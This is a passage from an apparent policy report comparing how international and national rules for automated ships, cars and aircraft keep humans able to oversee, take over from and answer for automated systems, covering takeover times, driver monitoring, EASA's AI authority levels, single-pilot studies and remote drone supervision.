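IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code in an "experience-building phase" before making the rules binding. The committee agreed in May 2026 to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The committee does not meet again until 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026), so it has not yet decided on a framework. The draft tasks for that session include designing the framework, a reporting form and a shared store of data.

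According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on the binding code should begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO records that several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

Even if the committee agrees on a framework in December, flag states will have only about a year to gather experience under it before drafting is due to begin. They can continue during the drafting, but there may be little to gather at first because few ships operate entirely without a crew. The current stage of Japan's national project, one of the efforts reported to the committee, uses four ships and two remote operations centres. Serious accidents are rare on any single ship, so a handful of vessels cannot show whether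 autonomous ships have fewer of them than conventional ships, though it can reveal faulty displays or confusing handovers.

The choice of what to report therefore matters more than the number of voyages. Leite Neves da Luz would test transfers of command, weak data links, competing alerts from several ships, overrides under time pressure, software updates that change who does what, and rescues by ships with nobody aboard. These tests would show whether masters can do what the code expects of them. Some delegations want standard reports so that such results can be compared, while others warn that developing countries lack the staff and expertise for a demanding system. The Cook Islands objected that the draft paid too little attention to the human element and asked how seafarers who lose their jobs would find other work.

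### Rivers and canals

IMO's code covers seagoing ships but not barges on rivers and canals. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, an intergovernmental body, makes common rules for shipping on that river. In 2018 it adopted a scale of automation for inland vessels that closely resembles SAE International's scale for cars. At Level 3, the software does all the navigating, but the boatmaster, the person in charge of the vessel, must respond to a request to intervene. At Level 4, the system must manage its own fallback without relying on the boatmaster to respond.

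The scale classifies vessels and does not by itself permit them to sail. But it clearly includes vessels that can cope without a human takeover, which paragraph 8.7.2 of the maritime code seems to exclude. Such a vessel may be easier to design for a canal than for the sea, because on a canal it can often stop at the bank. On a busy river with a strong current, stopping is harder, and the boatmaster has less time to respond than a ship's master in open water.

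The Netherlands uses exemptions from its ordinary shipping rules to admit automated and remotely controlled vessels. An exemption allows officials to set conditions for a particular vessel and waterway, such as a maximum speed or a minimum quality of data link. Case-by-case conditions suit a technology that is still changing, but they make the requirements for human control harder to compare between vessels. A Dutch exemption also does not bind authorities in neighbouring countries, and much of the traffic on the Rhine is international.

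## What the rules for road vehicles require

Road law began with the same idea as the maritime code, that somebody must be in charge, but has since moved further from that idea. Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 still required a driver to be present, but accepted systems that influence how a vehicle drives, as long as they met UN technical rules or the driver could override them or switch them off.

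Since July 2022, Article 34bis has treated the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with national law on how such vehicles operate. This applies only in the country whose law the system complies with. The article contains none of the six conditions. They depend on the technical rules for what a vehicle must be able to do before it can be sold, and on national traffic law about who may use it and who is responsible for it.

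Road law now has separate regimes for driver assistance and automated driving systems. A driver using assistance supervises throughout and remains responsible. An automated driving system does the driving itself, so the law has to specify which tasks remain for people. A single car can fall under both regimes during one journey.

### Where the driver must supervise

UN Regulation 171 governs systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision (Level 2 on the SAE scale). The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply well beyond Europe, published the original text (*UN Regulation No 171*, 2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024.

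The regulation focuses mostly on the driver's attention, because the driver is the main safeguard. Under the original text, the car checks that the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road. If the driver looks away for more than five seconds, the car must prompt them to look back. If they do not, it escalates the warnings and eventually stops. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 180 metres in five seconds, so the monitoring limits inattention but does not prevent it.

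Amendments have since reduced what the driver does. In *Mobiliteitsbeleid* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 15 May, the Dutch infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat) says that since September 2025 the rules have covered motorway systems that start manoeuvres by themselves or let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Another series of amendments would let cars start manoeuvres by themselves on all roads. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 171 among those due for a vote in June 2026, and the ministry expected the new series to apply from December 2026 or January 2027. Dutch drivers can already use Tesla's FSD Supervised, which can start manoeuvres by itself on all roads, under an exemption for features the rules do not yet cover.

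The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that the changes invite an "automation paradox". The car checks that drivers are looking ahead, but drivers who no longer steer or decide when to overtake have less reason to think about what they see. A camera can detect where they are looking, but not whether they have noticed that the car is about to overtake a cyclist on a bend.

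China's representative asked in January 2026 whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes the UN's vehicle papers. The question is fair, because the first major expansion came only a year after the original regulation. The Dutch ministry cites research showing that driver assistance mostly improves safety, but that research covers assistance in general and does not show that hands-off driving is safe. The ministry also credits its own test programme for improvements to the new rules, and the drafters did adopt strict requirements for monitoring the driver.

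### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, was the first international rule for a Level 3 system. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The original speed limit was 60 kilometres an hour, but later amendments raised it to 130 and allowed lane changes. The regulation calls a request for the driver to take over a "transition demand".

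Regulation 157 is more precise than SAE International about how long the driver has to respond to a demand to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins its manoeuvre to a safe stop, unless it has a severe fault. Until then it has to keep driving, and if a collision is imminent it has to brake or swerve by itself.

When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop beforehand if nobody responds. A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. If the car keeps its speed until it brakes, the system must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the motorway ends. An unexpected event gives no such margin, because the system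 can issue the demand only when it detects the event.

The regulation relies on the car rather than the driver for the fastest reactions. The 2021 text, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, to the vehicle in front at 60 kilometres an hour. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would travel 25 metres before braking. An alert driver might just manage, but one reading messages would not, so the car has to handle sudden braking ahead.

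A driver's fitness to take over is harder to specify than the time allowed for it. The car treats the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. These signs show whether a driver is awake, but whether someone who has been watching a film can make sense of a motorway junction in ten seconds needs to be tested by experiment.

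The regulation is stronger on the means of taking control and on record-keeping. Drivers can take over by steering or braking, and a data store logs each activation, transition demand, takeover and emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can therefore establish whether the person or the system was driving, which is often the first thing in dispute after a crash.

### The regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general. According to AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, it voted twice on the same requirements because countries belong to two different agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement, including Japan and Britain, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to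 the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

UN Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Its counterpart is Global Technical Regulation 26. Reports disagree about when the rules apply. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gave the date as "roughly one month" after adoption. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules told AFP that he expected January 2027, and the Dutch ministry had expected December or January. The later date is more credible, at least for Regulation 185, and carmakers cannot get approval under it until then.

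The new rules mostly follow the view that safety should rest on the machine. The system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to *UN automated driving regulation*, from the law firm Shoosmiths. Carmakers show this mainly through a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system for developing and running the technology, and they must monitor their vehicles on the road and report the results.

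According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these processes than on tests with a pass mark. This suits software that must handle widely varied traffic. A company could tailor its software to a fixed set of tests, much as the husky classifier learned to look for snow. But relying on processes also makes approval depend on how well officials can judge a long technical argument from a company that knows far more about the system than they do.

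The safety standard leaves room for interpretation. Under draft guidance, the competent and careful driver is a "general concept", and each manufacturer should explain how it applies the idea. The dispute over Waymo's crash record showed how much the choice of human benchmark can change the result. The working party aims to adopt the guidance in March 2027, two months after approvals could begin, according to the GlobalAutoRegs index. British officials have also pointed out that some requirements have no matching provisions for assessment. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework, not as the technology's "definitive validation".

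### Fallback users and remote staff

The new rules divide automated driving features into those that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, and those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, explains that a system with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a fallback state, which the regulation calls a "mitigated risk condition".

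Less than four months after the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted a series of amendments on takeovers. These are only proposals, and they come from parties that want stricter rules. They are nevertheless useful because each identifies something that the adopted text leaves open:

- The text does not clearly define when a takeover initiated by the system begins. The proposal would exclude an early notice to get ready, so that the notice does not use up the time allowed for the takeover itself.
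- A user should count as "suitably engaged" only if they are in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately. They should be able to look at several relevant places, since a driver checks mirrors as well as the road ahead.
- Films and other activities that the car offers during automated driving should stop as soon as the takeover begins.
- The car should reduce its own steering and braking gradually, and take full control again if the person is not driving safely.
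- If there is too little time for a safe takeover, the car should go to its fallback state and not hand over at all.

The last of these matters most for human control. It would stop a car from giving an unprepared person responsibility for a crash that neither could avoid, but it would also limit the person's means to intervene. For features that need no fallback user, another proposal would let the car begin a handover only if it determines that the person is available to drive. This restriction makes sense if a passenger has grabbed the wheel in a panic, but less sense if an alert passenger has seen a danger the car failed to detect.

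The rules contain little about remote staff. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the text mentions "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, the power to disable automated driving from a distance. The drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first version does not address. Britain has proposed distinguishing between termination, fleet management, assistance and remote driving, and possibly adding requirements for what the vehicle must do when expected help does not arrive. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments.

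Under the current text, a company can receive approval for a driverless taxi without meeting any detailed international standard for its remote assistants' screens, data links or workload. The safety case has to cover remote staff if the vehicle depends on them. That may be enough if the regulator is demanding, but it will be difficult to compare different companies' arrangements.

Vehicles must also carry a data store for automated driving. One drafting paper on the data store lists time-stamped records of activations, departures from the operational design domain and fallback responses, along with sensor data from around the time of a collision. Even a full record of a car's actions may not explain them. Japan has raised this problem for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision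 or find its root cause.

### From approval to the road

The European Union acted before the UN and has approved fully automated vehicles since 2022, but only for four kinds of use and up to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting the registration limit for one of these uses, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user.

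The conditions for valet parking are unusually specific about people's roles and responsibilities. An operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation and designate the people responsible. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, even if a car park company runs the service. Tests must show that someone outside the car can override or deactivate the system.

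For someone inside the car, the result of an intervention is less certain. In the test, a person uses the controls and the car then continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". Pressing the brake may therefore stop the car or have some other effect declared by the manufacturer. This is probably acceptable at no more than 30 kilometres an hour, when the car must avoid every collision in its path, but it would be more worrying on an ordinary road.

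Type approval allows a vehicle on to the market but does not determine how people may use it. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat told the Dutch parliament that the country's traffic law is based on human behaviour, including how it sets speed limits and how police enforce them. Manufacturers will be able to apply for European approval from 2027, and the ministry is still working out the conditions for using approved vehicles in the Netherlands. More than twenty European countries are comparing their approaches to licences, liability and enforcement.

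For now, Dutch trials need a safety driver who can take over. The ministry's definition covers drivers in the vehicle and those working remotely, but a remote driver depends on a data link to do what someone in the driver's seat can do directly, such as brake. The government will reconsider the role in a bill on testing, which it hopes to publish for consultation in 2026.

### Germany, Britain and California

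National laws differ in how they treat the person who still has a role when nobody has to drive. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes vehicles with a "user-in-charge" from those without one. The Act cannot work fully without detailed regulations, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027. California has regulated driverless testing since 2018 and added new duties from July 2026.

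| Condition | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The vehicle proposes manoeuvres and sends data for judging them | The user must be able to perceive a transition demand | The company monitors the vehicle and its data link during tests |
| Time | The vehicle signals early and can wait in a safe state | The user has long enough to prepare and take over | Companies have two minutes to act on an order to clear an area |
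| Means | The supervisor approves manoeuvres or deactivates the vehicle | The user has the controls; an operator responds to problems if there is no user | Emergency services can speak to staff through the vehicle |
| Fitness | Technical qualification, driving licence and training | The user must be fit and licensed to drive; the operator must be competent | Remote operators in tests need a licence and training |
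| Assigned responsibility | Separate duties for manufacturer, keeper and supervisor | An authorised company answers for the driving; a licensed operator oversees journeys without a user | Police can send the manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation |
| Record | The keeper stores data on incidents and interventions | Companies share data; independent inspectors investigate incidents | The vehicle keeps sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision |

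In Germany, the supervisor approves manoeuvres but does not drive. If a lorry blocks the lane, the vehicle stops, proposes a way round and waits for approval. The vehicle must refuse an instruction that would endanger anyone and enter its fallback state if the data link fails. A late camera picture matters much less here than it did for the driverless shuttle, because nobody expects the supervisor to brake for a pedestrian. The law also requires the keeper to store data on the link's delay and bandwidth in certain events, so investigators can check for delays.

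Responding to a vehicle's requests for approval is a job well suited to a person, but the arrangement works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help. A vehicle that drives into a flooded street without detecting the danger will not request approval. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle, but the law does not require them to watch each vehicle constantly, and one person may oversee several.

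According to a French transport ministry paper (DGITM, 2024), France further divides the work between an operator, who carries out remote interventions, and a supervisor, who checks that the operator follows the procedures. This makes the supervisor responsible for noticing poor practice before an accident, but the arrangement would need a clear rule about who decides when the two disagree.

In Britain, the user-in-charge sits where they can take control but need not watch the road. While the automated feature is driving, they cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how the vehicle drives, though they keep other duties, such as having insurance. The immunity ends when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out. The vehicle must keep driving safely until then and be able to deal with a user who never responds.

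The immunity addresses the complaint that the law blames people for things they could not control by moving responsibility for the driving to the company that obtained the authorisation. Under the test for authorisation, a vehicle does not count as driving itself if somebody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a carmaker cannot claim the benefits of self-driving while relying on a watchful human. The remaining weakness is that a user who has misunderstood the demand becomes responsible again when the time runs out, without having regained control.

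British law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report with its counterpart for England and Wales preceded the Act, had also considered requiring them to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents to its consultation thought all three standards were too low.

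The United States has no federal equivalent of these approvals. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, most of which assume that someone is driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined how 81 of these standards apply to new designs (*Technical Translation Research*, 2025). The states regulate driving itself. American support for the new UN rules does not change this immediately. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for incorporating the rules, and may conclude that it cannot.

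The federal agency is also revising its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on remote assistance and oversight. Comments are open until July 2027, so binding federal rules on remote staff are unlikely soon. California's newer law responds to a problem that cities have already had. It lets fire and police services order a company's vehicles out of an emergency area, and the company has to direct them to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This gives public authorities some control, though the Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance for about that long.

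### The charge that practice falls short

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) argue in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* that road practice, regulation and vehicle design all fall short of meaningful human control. They draw on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts agreed that control over Level 2 and Level 3 cars is often not meaningful, because the task is too demanding for drivers and many misunderstand the system or do not know which mode it is in. They also criticised exaggerated marketing, outdated driving tests, the lack of backup when humans fail and unclear responsibility.

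The workshop is weak evidence of how common these problems are, because it opened with a presentation on meaningful human control and the paper reports general agreement without ranking the issues. Calvert and Zgonnikov also describe a Level 3 driver as someone who must remain vigilant at all times, whereas SAE International requires only that the person respond to an alert. Their objection still applies in a narrower form, because a person who is free to stop watching may be even less able to take over.

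The newer rules address some of the criticisms. A vehicle that stops by itself when its user doesn't respond provides the backup that the experts found missing, although it may stop in a live traffic lane. Britain's immunity and the German division of duties are better than what Calvert and Zgonnikov call "nominal liability", where the law names someone as accountable without settling who is really responsible. The British Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

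Training has changed more slowly. Learner drivers in the Netherlands have had to answer theory questions about driver assistance since April 2026, but this requirement doesn't apply to people who already have a licence. The experts wanted continuous assessment of drivers, perhaps with simulators like those for airline pilots. None of the rules described here requires such assessment for ordinary motorists, and it would be expensive and unpopular.

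The experts also wanted safety certification to keep up with software updates. The UN regulation's audits and monitoring partly meet this aim, but the drafters are still discussing when an update should count as significant. A Dutch proposal would regulate AI through the manufacturer's internal processes instead of requiring a new approval each time a model changes. That would let companies fix faults faster, but a car's limits might change soon after a driver has learned them.

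The criticisms of Level 2 remain largely unanswered, and they are more pressing now that the latest amendments to Regulation 171 allow the car to do more while the driver stays responsible for everything it does. The amendments also affect far more people than the rules on driverless vehicles do. China and the United States together had about 8,000 driverless taxis in 2025, while the average new car sold in the Netherlands has nine driver assistance systems.

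## What the rules for aircraft require

Road law now lets some vehicles travel without a driver, but the rules for international aviation still assume a pilot for every flight, in the cockpit or at a remote station. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, publishes these rules as annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Unlike the code for automated ships, ICAO's standards bind its member states, although a state can notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

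Annex 2, ICAO's *Rules of the Air*, gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". The pilot in command is responsible for following the rules of the air even while a colleague or the autopilot is flying, and may depart from them when safety makes this absolutely necessary. A captain who is dangerously short of fuel can therefore turn towards the nearest runway against a controller's instructions.

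This settles who decides, but it does not ensure that the captain knows what the autopilot is about to do or can stop it in time. Pilots depend for that on the bodies that certify aircraft, mainly EASA in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

### Information and means in a conventional cockpit

CS 25.1302, part of EASA's design standard for large aeroplanes, covers the equipment that pilots use. The FAA has a closely matching rule with the same number. Manufacturers must give the crew the controls and information they need, in a clear form that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously wherever its behaviour matters to the flight, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably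 expect crews to make.

Suppose two pilots set the autopilot to climb to their assigned altitude of 10,000 feet and level off. Just before it levels off, one of them adjusts the rate of climb. This cancels the instruction to level off, and the aircraft climbs past 10,000 feet. A better design would respond to the adjustment the same way every time, show clearly that the instruction was no longer active and let the pilots restore it at once. A separate rule requires a quick-disconnect control for each pilot, so they could also disconnect the autopilot.

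In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA explains that most of CS 25.1302 is meant to prevent errors by making the cockpit easier to use, while the last part deals with errors that happen anyway. EASA considers it impossible to predict the probability of crew error, which is a good reason to require a way to recover from errors as well as evidence that they will be rare.

"Appropriate to the task" is a more workable standard than the one for ships, under which crews and remote operators should "always" be able to take over "without risk". But it leaves more to the judgement of manufacturers and regulators, who can be wrong. For example, regulators had certified the software that repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed.

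### How much authority learning software leaves the pilot

Software that has learned from examples is harder to make predictable, because no programmer wrote the rules it follows. EASA's guidance therefore divides artificial intelligence into three main levels according to how much authority the user keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

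| Level | What the software does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | A display that makes other aircraft easier to detect |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | An assistant that proposes a diversion airport |
| 2A | Decides and acts; the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Automatic preparation of the aircraft for its approach |
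| 2B | Decides and acts more independently; the user can still intervene in every action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None, as there is no user | A fully autonomous flight |

A user at Level 3A is in much the same position as a driver at SAE Level 3, but the scales differ. EASA grades a system by its highest capability, and the grade doesn't change when people and software divide the work differently during a flight.

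Like an SAE level, an EASA level does not show whether the person can perform the role. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It called for a workable human role, including training, alerts, an override and a means of recovery. It also suggested asking applicants whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

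None of this guidance is binding law yet, but EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through "special conditions", which are requirements written for a particular design. The 2024 paper covers Levels 1 and 2 and is limited to software that stops learning before approval.

EASA published the proposed third issue, which adds Level 3, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which respond to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would build this general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference includes the first proposal but not the second.

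### Explanations that arrive in time

From Level 1B upwards, EASA wants software to give the pilot clear, valid and relevant explanations, so that the pilot can judge whether a decision is appropriate. If an assistant recommends diverting to a particular airport, for example, the pilot may need to know which weather source it used and how it weighed fuel against risk. Two pilots comparing the recommendation with their own view should know whether they and the assistant are using the same weather data.

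More detail is not always better, because reading it takes attention. EASA asks designers to adapt the level of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much the user trusts the system. A pilot should be able to ask for more detail.

The software should also indicate how confident it is in its output, monitor whether conditions are still within its operational design domain, and warn the pilot early enough to act if they become unsafe for it. Training should cover how to respond to such warnings. These requirements are especially valuable because they help the pilot recognize when not to rely on the software, whereas a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would encourage the pilot to trust it.

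At Level 2B, the software and the pilot should share an understanding of the situation. The software should be able to propose a better plan when a busy pilot fixes on a poor one, and accept the pilot's refusal. EASA also wants it to detect poor decisions in time-critical situations, perhaps by recognising stress in the pilot's voice, and alert the pilot. The pilot and the software would then check each other's decisions. However, the software would have to distinguish a poor decision from a sensible one that the pilot based on something the software has not detected, and a false alarm would distract the pilot when they have least attention to spare.

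The timing of an explanation depends on what the software is about to do. Lowering the undercarriage changes how an aircraft flies, so the crew should hear about it beforehand. The explanation can come afterwards if the situation is too urgent for it to help. EASA gives no minimum times, but one of its examples shows how little time there can be. At Level 2A, software might decide at the decision height whether to continue an automatic landing or climb away, and the pilot could overrule it. With a typical decision height of 200 feet, an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute would be about 17 seconds from the runway (200 ÷ 700 = 0.29 minutes). A pilot who is watching the approach and ready to climb away would have enough time to overrule the software, but not if they first had to read why it chose to land.

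Pilots' training before the flight therefore has to replace some of the explanation given during it. EASA calls this "latent explainability", meaning that crews who know how a system works can interpret its behaviour for themselves. The scheme relies more on training when crews have less time to decide, and it works only if they are awake and alert enough to use what they know.

### Fitness and the second pilot

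Large airliners have two pilots, who check each other's work and can take over from each other. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit for long periods of the cruise while the other sleeps. According to EASA, they argued that existing automation, with new procedures and training, makes this possible and could eventually lead to flights with only one pilot.

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas. The researchers had to determine whether the cruise proposal could be as safe as flying with a normal crew of two, allowing for the short "controlled rest" that pilots already sometimes take in their seats. EASA asked them to build a framework for assessing the risks and to investigate the main hazards and possible remedies. The work on whole flights with one pilot was more preliminary. For this part, EASA reports that they reviewed the literature and examined commercial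 operations that already use a single pilot.

Much of the study concerned pilots' fitness. Its separate reports include EASA's *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* and *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, which also covers fatigue and boredom. Sleep inertia is the grogginess that follows waking, so a pilot who has just woken may be present and qualified but not yet fit to take over.

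The study concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). According to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the study found that today's cockpits could not adequately make up for a pilot's incapacitation, fatigue or drowsiness, or for the loss of cross-checking. The more limited cruise proposal also failed to meet the standard of equivalent safety.

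EASA then paused its work towards new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what EASA wants before it reconsiders, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous safety backups. The study found that nobody could yet show single-pilot flight to be as safe as flight with two pilots. It did not show that single-pilot flight is less safe, so the headline "rules out" goes too far. The lack of evidence is still a sound reason to stop work on a proposal that would remove a safeguard.

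A sleeping colleague is a weak safeguard, for example when the cabin loses pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen can act usefully for roughly 30 to 60 seconds. Two pilots in their seats can each put on a mask and check that the other has done so. If a lone pilot fumbles the mask, those seconds will probably pass before the colleague in the bunk can wake, get oxygen, reach the cockpit and understand the emergency.

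### When the machine takes over from the pilot

In an emergency automatic landing, a machine takes control from a pilot who can no longer fly, which is the reverse of the usual takeover. When airliners land automatically in fog, a trained crew monitors the landing and can abandon it. The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland, the best-known emergency system, in 2020 for a small turboprop that one pilot can fly.

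A passenger can start Autoland with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot appears unresponsive. It chooses a runway based on factors such as weather, fuel and terrain, then alerts air traffic control by radio and tells the passengers what is happening. After landing, it brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can disengage it.

An unconscious pilot cannot exercise final authority. A passenger can start the system but doesn't know enough to supervise it. The relevant human decisions came earlier, when engineers designed the system, the FAA approved it and the pilot showed the passengers the button. This is the strongest case in aviation for making safety depend on the machine, because without it there may be no control at all.

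The case is less simple when the pilots are conscious. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland landed it near Denver. According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots had put on their oxygen masks, but the system started automatically because the cabin pressure had fallen too far. They decided to leave it on because of the ice, cloud and mountains around them and the unexplained fault. Autoland's automatic radio message reported that the pilot was incapacitated.

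The system had inferred from the cabin pressure that the pilots could not fly, which was reasonable but wrong. The pilots kept control in an important sense, because they could disengage the system and chose to let it land. However, the false message misinformed controllers, who may plan differently if they believe that nobody aboard can fly than if they know that two pilots are watching. The operator also described the system as all or nothing, which limited how far the crew could share the work with it.

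An automatic landing system for airliners could address part of EASA's concern about single-pilot flight, the risk that the pilot collapses. It would not replace cross-checking by a second pilot, because it would not take over when a conscious pilot enters the wrong altitude without noticing the mistake.

### Who is responsible when nobody flies by hand

ICAO treats the person at the remote station of an aircraft with nobody aboard as a pilot, with a pilot's authority. The operator designates a remote pilot in command, who, like a captain, is in charge of the safe conduct of the flight. Under the ICAO definition reproduced in *RPAS Pilot-in-Command*, a licensed remote pilot provides "real-time piloting control" of a remotely piloted aircraft. An aircraft that no one can influence in flight does not fit this definition.

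"Real-time" allows for some delay. An aircraft's signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground through a geostationary satellite, and the pilot's command takes as long to return. In that half-second, an aircraft descending at 3.5 metres a second to land sinks about 1.7 metres. The delay hardly matters when a remote pilot changes the autopilot's altitude in cruise, but it makes landing by hand difficult.

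Annex 6, Part IV contains ICAO's standards for international operations of remotely piloted aircraft. According to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, it took effect in July 2024 and becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. Companies that operate these aircraft will need an operator certificate, much as airlines do. ICAO's *Annex 6* also covers remote flight crews and limits on their duty time, so it deals with the operator's organisation and the pilot's fitness as well as the aircraft.

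Even with the certificate, flights by aircraft without a pilot aboard will still need special authorisation from states. According to Unmanned Airspace, ICAO is still completing technical provisions on the control link, on interception by military aircraft and on "detect and avoid", the technology that replaces looking out of the window for other traffic. ICAO has therefore gone further in assigning responsibility to remote pilots than in standardising the information and means they need.

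The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the "open" category, such as a hobbyist filming in a field, need no prior authorisation. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and its requirements resemble those for crewed aircraft. EASA describes this approach as centred on the operation as well as the aircraft.

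Under EU law, a remote pilot can be someone who only monitors an automatic flight, provided they can intervene and change its course at any time. In an autonomous flight, no remote pilot can intervene, so the operator must allocate the pilot's usual responsibilities and tasks to others for every phase of the flight. Someone is still answerable for planning the route and checking the drone, but nobody can correct its course over a town. The operator and the authority that approves the flight have to deal with that danger beforehand.

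In the United States, most small drones currently fly under Part 107 of the FAA's rules. A remote pilot in command is directly responsible for each flight, has final authority over it and normally has to keep the drone in sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, such as deliveries. The details below come from that proposal, and a final rule may differ.

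Part 108 would move responsibility from a pilot to a company. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who would monitor the drones and intervene if needed. The coordinators would not need pilot licences, because they would give the drones simple commands, such as to return home, and could not fly them by hand. This suits highly automated drones better than treating someone as the pilot of each one. However, it would separate responsibility for the whole operation from the monitoring of a particular drone, so the supervisor and coordinator would both need to know who decides when a flight goes wrong. The number of drones per coordinator would affect whether the coordinator has time to decide.

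The same difficulty will arise in larger aircraft at EASA's Level 3. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two forms of oversight in the proposed third issue of the guidance. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system alerts them, while in delegated oversight an independent technical system imitates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

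An independent software monitor may well catch dangers faster than a person could, but it can hardly be called human oversight. No one can hold software responsible, so delegated oversight would still need a named person who understands the monitor's limits and decides when to rely on it. The tracing condition in the Delft account requires such a person. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision when automation is advanced, but it does not propose an answer.

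### A record for three purposes

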